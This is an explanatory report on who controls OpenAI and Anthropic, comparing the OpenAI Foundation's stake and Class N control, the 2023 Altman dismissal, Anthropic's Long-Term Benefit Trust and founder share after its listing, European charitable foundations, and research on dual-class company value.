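The day after OpenAI announced a stake of over $100 billion for its nonprofit, Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject the plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* called the nonprofit already a "rubber stamp" for the business. The group argued that holding so much stock would turn the nonprofit into a corporate foundation that promoted the company's interests. It wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to new charities, or at least to give the shares to independent charities.

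Some of Public Citizen's evidence concerns lobbying. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI believed regulation of AI was essential. By early 2025, OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. This change is decent evidence that commercial interests were winning, but it happened before the nonprofit received its 26% in ordinary shares, so those shares cannot have been the cause. It also doesn't show how a nonprofit with no financial interest would behave, since this one was still due all profits above the caps.

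OpenAI and its critics largely agree that owning shares makes the Foundation care more about growth, but they disagree about how often growth conflicts with the mission. Growth pays for safety research, and a disaster that destroyed OpenAI would also wipe out most of the Foundation's wealth, so its financial interests and its mission often favor the same decisions. They conflict when a model is profitable but its risks fall mainly on other people. The critics' concern is more convincing in those cases, which the Foundation's control exists to handle.

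In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The Foundation then owned an estimated 23% to 24% of the company, so a large stake does not rule out commercially costly delays. But NPR attributed the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers, not to the Foundation. The delay also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure to slow down.

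Records of the Safety and Security Committee's decisions would be better evidence. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Records of members discussing the share price or money for grants would support the critics. Votes by individual directors would help separate the effect of ownership from the effect of the shared board. All eleven Foundation directors serve an organization with the same stake, but two of them, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not directors of the company. If those two regularly favored delays that the other nine opposed, the overlap between the boards would be a likelier explanation than the Foundation's shares.

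If the Foundation became more willing to delay models after selling many of its shares and diversifying, its financial interest had probably been holding it back. The two formal requests for delay so far are too few to show such a pattern, and more capable models might require more delays regardless of what the Foundation owned.

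## What happened where controllers owned little

Special voting rights have usually survived when their holder owned little of the company, but holders with these rights have not always prevailed in disputes. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in November 2023, yet it reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman within five days because almost all the staff threatened to leave. Britain's Wellcome Trust lost control of its company after selling most of its shares, which carried no special voting rights.

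### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being "consistently candid". According to an internal memo quoted in Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023), the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance. Newsday reported that the board refused to give specific reasons.

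The investors had no say in the decision (The Economist, *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*). Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI but could not tell it what to do, because the directors did not answer to shareholders (Confino, 2023).

On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. On Tuesday, Aspan (2023) described the dismissal as a rare case in which purpose prevailed over profit. Late that day, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

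The nonprofit's reported 2% stake played no part in the legal side of the dispute, since nobody outvoted the directors or had the power to remove them. The table changes one fact at a time to show what did matter. The effects it lists are judgments.

| Change to the facts of 2023 | Likely effect on the board's position |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit owns 60% of the company | Staff can still leave, and the nonprofit loses more if they do |
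| Most staff support the dismissal | Investors can still withhold money, but that takes months to hurt |
| No other company can hire the whole staff at once | The threat to resign is much less believable |
| OpenAI has enough cash and computing power for several years | Microsoft has less leverage, but the staff have as much as before |
| The board explains its reasons in detail | Some staff may take its side |

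OpenAI's dependence on its staff probably mattered most. The staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed. OpenAI's dependence on capital made the threat worse, because Microsoft supplied its computing power, and Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment.

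A larger stake might even have made the board give in sooner. At an $86 billion valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $1.7 billion and a 60% stake would have been worth about $52 billion. According to the staff letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." That position would have been harder to hold with $52 billion of the charity's money at risk. The nonprofit still had money at stake, however, because it was due all profits above the investors' caps.

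The Foundation is more exposed to this kind of pressure today because its stake is worth about $274 billion at the November 2026 price. OpenAI also still depends on staff and capital. It has several thousand employees, so no competitor could easily hire them all in a weekend, but many own valuable shares. No public term lets Amazon withhold its unpaid $35 billion over a dispute about the board, but OpenAI will need more investors, and they could decline to take part.

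### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the company's single Class T share, is a controller with no economic stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its stock market listing in November 2026, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on matters put to shareholders generally.

The trust gained this power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a right to elect a growing number of directors, with the increases tied to the passage of time and the amount of money Anthropic raised. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, although one of those seats needs an additional approval.

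The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so their incentives are close to those of a controller with a 0% stake, who loses nothing when the share price falls. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust also doesn't have to fund grants from company stock. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a separate Public Benefit Fund, and Lichtenberg reports that those shares carry no ordinary votes. The fund can sell them to pay for charitable work without affecting the trust's power.

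#### Who can overrule the trust

The shareholder majorities needed to change the trust's powers are the hardest part of the structure to confirm. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older version of the company's charter, which set two alternative thresholds. One required approval from several groups of shareholders, including holders of 75% of the votes of most preferred stock. The other required 85% of all ordinary voting power, excluding the trust's own share. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's partly because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, a feature the magazine called a "kill switch."

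Those past thresholds are not a guide to the current terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) examined the charter in force shortly before the listing and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any mechanism for ending the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

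Anthropic's listing gave the founders' company its Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Other employees were to receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a planned employee class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

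If that is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised informally in 2023. An open vote is more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, but the trust would then be weakest when founders and staff agree, which is when an outside check on them would be most useful. OpenAI's Foundation is in a better legal position, since no vote of staff or investors can take away its Class N stock without its consent.

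#### What changed with the listing

The trust kept its four seats. The main change was in the other three.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Common shareholders | All general votes, 50.1% of which belong to the founders' share |
| One | Holders of voting preferred stock | All general votes, 50.1% of which belong to the founders' share |

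Outside investors therefore lost the only seat reserved for them. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast the Class F share's votes, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. If there is no majority, Lichtenberg adds, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

The founders' voting power is also far larger than their economic stake. Each owned about 240 million shares before the listing. If the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund were 5% of the company, the seven founders together owned about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. If nothing else changed, the founders would keep about 2% of the company after these gifts and still have 50.1% of the general vote, because new shares cannot dilute the Class F share. A founder can give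 away up to 98% of their shares and still take part.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share lapses. Staggered terms slow a hostile bidder, who could replace only about a third of the board each year.

The trust has not always used its power. Jay Kreps, a director in one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. During those months, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Anthropic's chief executive could normally break a tie, so the trust had no working majority even though nobody had diluted or amended its rights. The trustees must also notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making new appointments, and its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a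 co-founder.

#### Raising money without giving investors control

Anthropic's listing is the closest test of whether investors will provide money on OpenAI's scale without a say over the board. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after fees from the listing and a concurrent private sale, almost as much as investors committed to OpenAI in March. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of stock in the private sale, all of it in a class with no general vote. Public investors bought shares that together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote.

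Anthropic had warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. The company had already chosen not to build some commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators. The shares still closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, above the offer price of $83.

Anthropic's investors accepted a controller with no stake, even when the company had roughly $900 billion of spending commitments. This is evidence that OpenAI need not weaken the Foundation's rights in order to list. Fortune had quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should its structure make it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation.

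The comparison has a weakness, however, in that investors may have bought the shares because they trusted the founders, who run the business and own a valuable stake in it. Nobody knows how these investors would react if the trust dismissed the founders or held back a profitable model. OpenAI's 2023 crisis gave its investors a reason to worry about such decisions, but they have committed far more money to the company since then.

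### Foundations with extra votes

In northern Europe, charitable foundations have controlled large companies for decades, usually through shares with extra votes. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation and Carlsberg Foundation are well-known examples. Germany's Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, separates ownership from control even more sharply.

| Controller | Approximate share of capital | Approximate share of votes | What limits dilution |
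|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% | 77% | It may not sell its high-vote shares, which it keeps in a holding company |
| Carlsberg Foundation | 30% | 77% | Its charter requires a minimum holding |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | Almost none | 93% | Bosch is not listed and grows mainly on profits and loans |

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of Bosch but has no voting rights. Those belong to Industrietreuhand, a partnership whose members are mostly current and former business leaders. As at Anthropic, the body that chooses the company's leaders does not get the profits.

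Unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, the two Danish foundations' special shares, which carry ten times as many votes as ordinary ones, can lose their majority through dilution. If shares with *k* votes each make up a fraction *a* of a company's capital, and all other shares have one vote, their portion of the votes is:

**k × a ÷ (k × a + 1 − a)**

This is more than half only while *a* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the limit is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The table shows what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation had ten-vote shares instead of Class N stock, using the earlier estimates of its future stake.

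| Foundation's economic stake | Its votes with ten votes per share |
|---|---|
| 21.9%, current estimate | 74% |
| 16.2%, slow decline | 66% |
| 9.7%, fast decline | 52% |
| 8.3%, heavy fundraising and larger grants | 47.5% |

Under the Danish design, the Foundation would lose its majority within ten years in the last case.

#### Using control at Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in 2025, after the drugmaker's share price fell by more than half from its peak. The foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board, but the two could not agree on how extensive the changes should be. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. The next month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board as well.

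The foundation held 77% of the votes, so it could not lose that election. If its votes had matched its 28% of the capital, it would have needed substantial support from other investors. The case shows that a charity with a minority of the capital can overhaul the board of a very large listed company. The foundation also had a business motive, since it thought the company was responding too slowly to its competitors. OpenAI's Foundation is more likely to face a situation in which its mission requires a decision that investors dislike.

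The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital, which limited how many shares Carlsberg could issue. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule to require 51% of the votes and only 25% of the capital. A year later, Carlsberg sold about $6 billion of new shares to help buy much of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and the foundation's share of the capital fell from about 51% to 30%.

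The foundation had accepted a smaller stake in return for a larger company, and it remained in control. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026, but its March round was about 20 times as large. If the OpenAI Foundation had been required to keep at least 25%, that round would have taken it below the minimum as soon as the first payments arrived.

#### A charity that sold its way out of control

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, once owned all of the drugmaker Wellcome. A stock market listing in 1986 reduced its holding to about three quarters. In 1992 it sold another £2.3 billion of shares to spread its investments, which left it with about 40%.

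In January 1995 the rival drugmaker Glaxo bid about £9 billion for Wellcome, and the Wellcome Trust agreed to sell its remaining shares unless somebody offered more. Wellcome's directors looked for another buyer but did not find one. The merger ended the company's independence, and the trust became one of the richest charities in the world.

Each of the Wellcome Trust's shares in the company carried one vote, so every sale to pay for research also reduced its control. The OpenAI Foundation can avoid this by selling only ordinary shares. But the Wellcome trustees gave up control deliberately. They saw the company mainly as a source of money for research, so they considered a good price reason enough to sell. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could reason the same way about its Class N stock if they came to see the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker.

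### Studies of votes and company value

To test the theory that controllers with small stakes harm other shareholders, researchers have measured the gap between a controller's share of the votes and its share of the capital. Most find that a wider gap is associated with a lower company value, at least in older companies.

Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, compared about 800 companies in eight East Asian countries during the financial crisis that began in 1997. The crisis hit them all unexpectedly and made new investment less attractive, which gave controllers more reason to take money for themselves. Stock returns were 10 to 20 percentage points lower at companies where insiders had much more control than ownership.

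Many of those controllers were families that could move money to other businesses they owned. The OpenAI Foundation's directors cannot do that with the Foundation's shares, and US law protects investors better. The finding still suggests the risk is greatest during a downturn, when OpenAI would also find it hardest to raise money.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied US companies with two classes of stock between 1995 and 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the capital, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Founders may choose two classes of stock for reasons that also affect the company's value, so the researchers predicted which companies would have two classes from features such as whether a company was named after a person. With this method, the estimated effects were about the same size but less statistically certain.

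Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that where the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake was wider, chief executives earned more, acquisitions did more damage to shareholders, and investors placed less value on each extra dollar of the company's cash. The last result matters most for OpenAI because it raises enormous amounts of cash from investors.

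Insiders in the American sample typically had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the capital. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint all of OpenAI's directors but owns about 22% of the capital, a much wider gap than those behind these estimates. It is also a charity, so its own directors cannot keep the gains from control for themselves. The American results are therefore a warning about how people at OpenAI might behave, but not a reliable estimate of the cost.

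Lichtenberg also cites a contrary finding by Jay Ritter about newly listed technology companies. Since 1980, those with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not be the cause, because founders with the most promising companies are best able to insist on them.

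The age of the companies explains part of the disagreement. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compared US companies with one and two classes of shares from the time they listed. Those with two classes had higher valuations at first, but on average the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a similar pattern in 2018 among 157 companies with unequal votes. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose special votes had no expiry date were worth significantly less than those whose special votes had an expiry date.

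If OpenAI lists in 2027 and follows the average, investors would start to discount its shares because of its structure between about 2033 and 2036. By then the Foundation's stake could be well below today's level. The discount would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would make each new share issue more dilutive.

#### What foundation ownership adds

Companies owned by foundations seem to do better than the theory predicts. Research by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and others suggests that Danish companies owned by foundations have about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. Selection probably explains part of this difference, because founders tend to leave a business to a foundation after it has succeeded.

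Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, also found that these companies change their managers less often and finance themselves more cautiously. Their cautious financing makes it hard to apply the results to OpenAI. A brewer or drugmaker that pays for its growth out of profits can keep the same controller for a century because it seldom needs outside capital. None of the Danish companies has raised outside capital on anything like OpenAI's scale.

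Another Danish finding applies better to OpenAI because it concerns who sits on the boards. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Yale law professor Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, examined more than 100 companies owned by foundations. Companies were more profitable when the foundation was more distant from the people running the business, for instance because fewer people served on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that a separate foundation board judges managers more objectively.

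The result is a correlation and concerns profit rather than safety. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a board that may have to stop its company from releasing a product, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.
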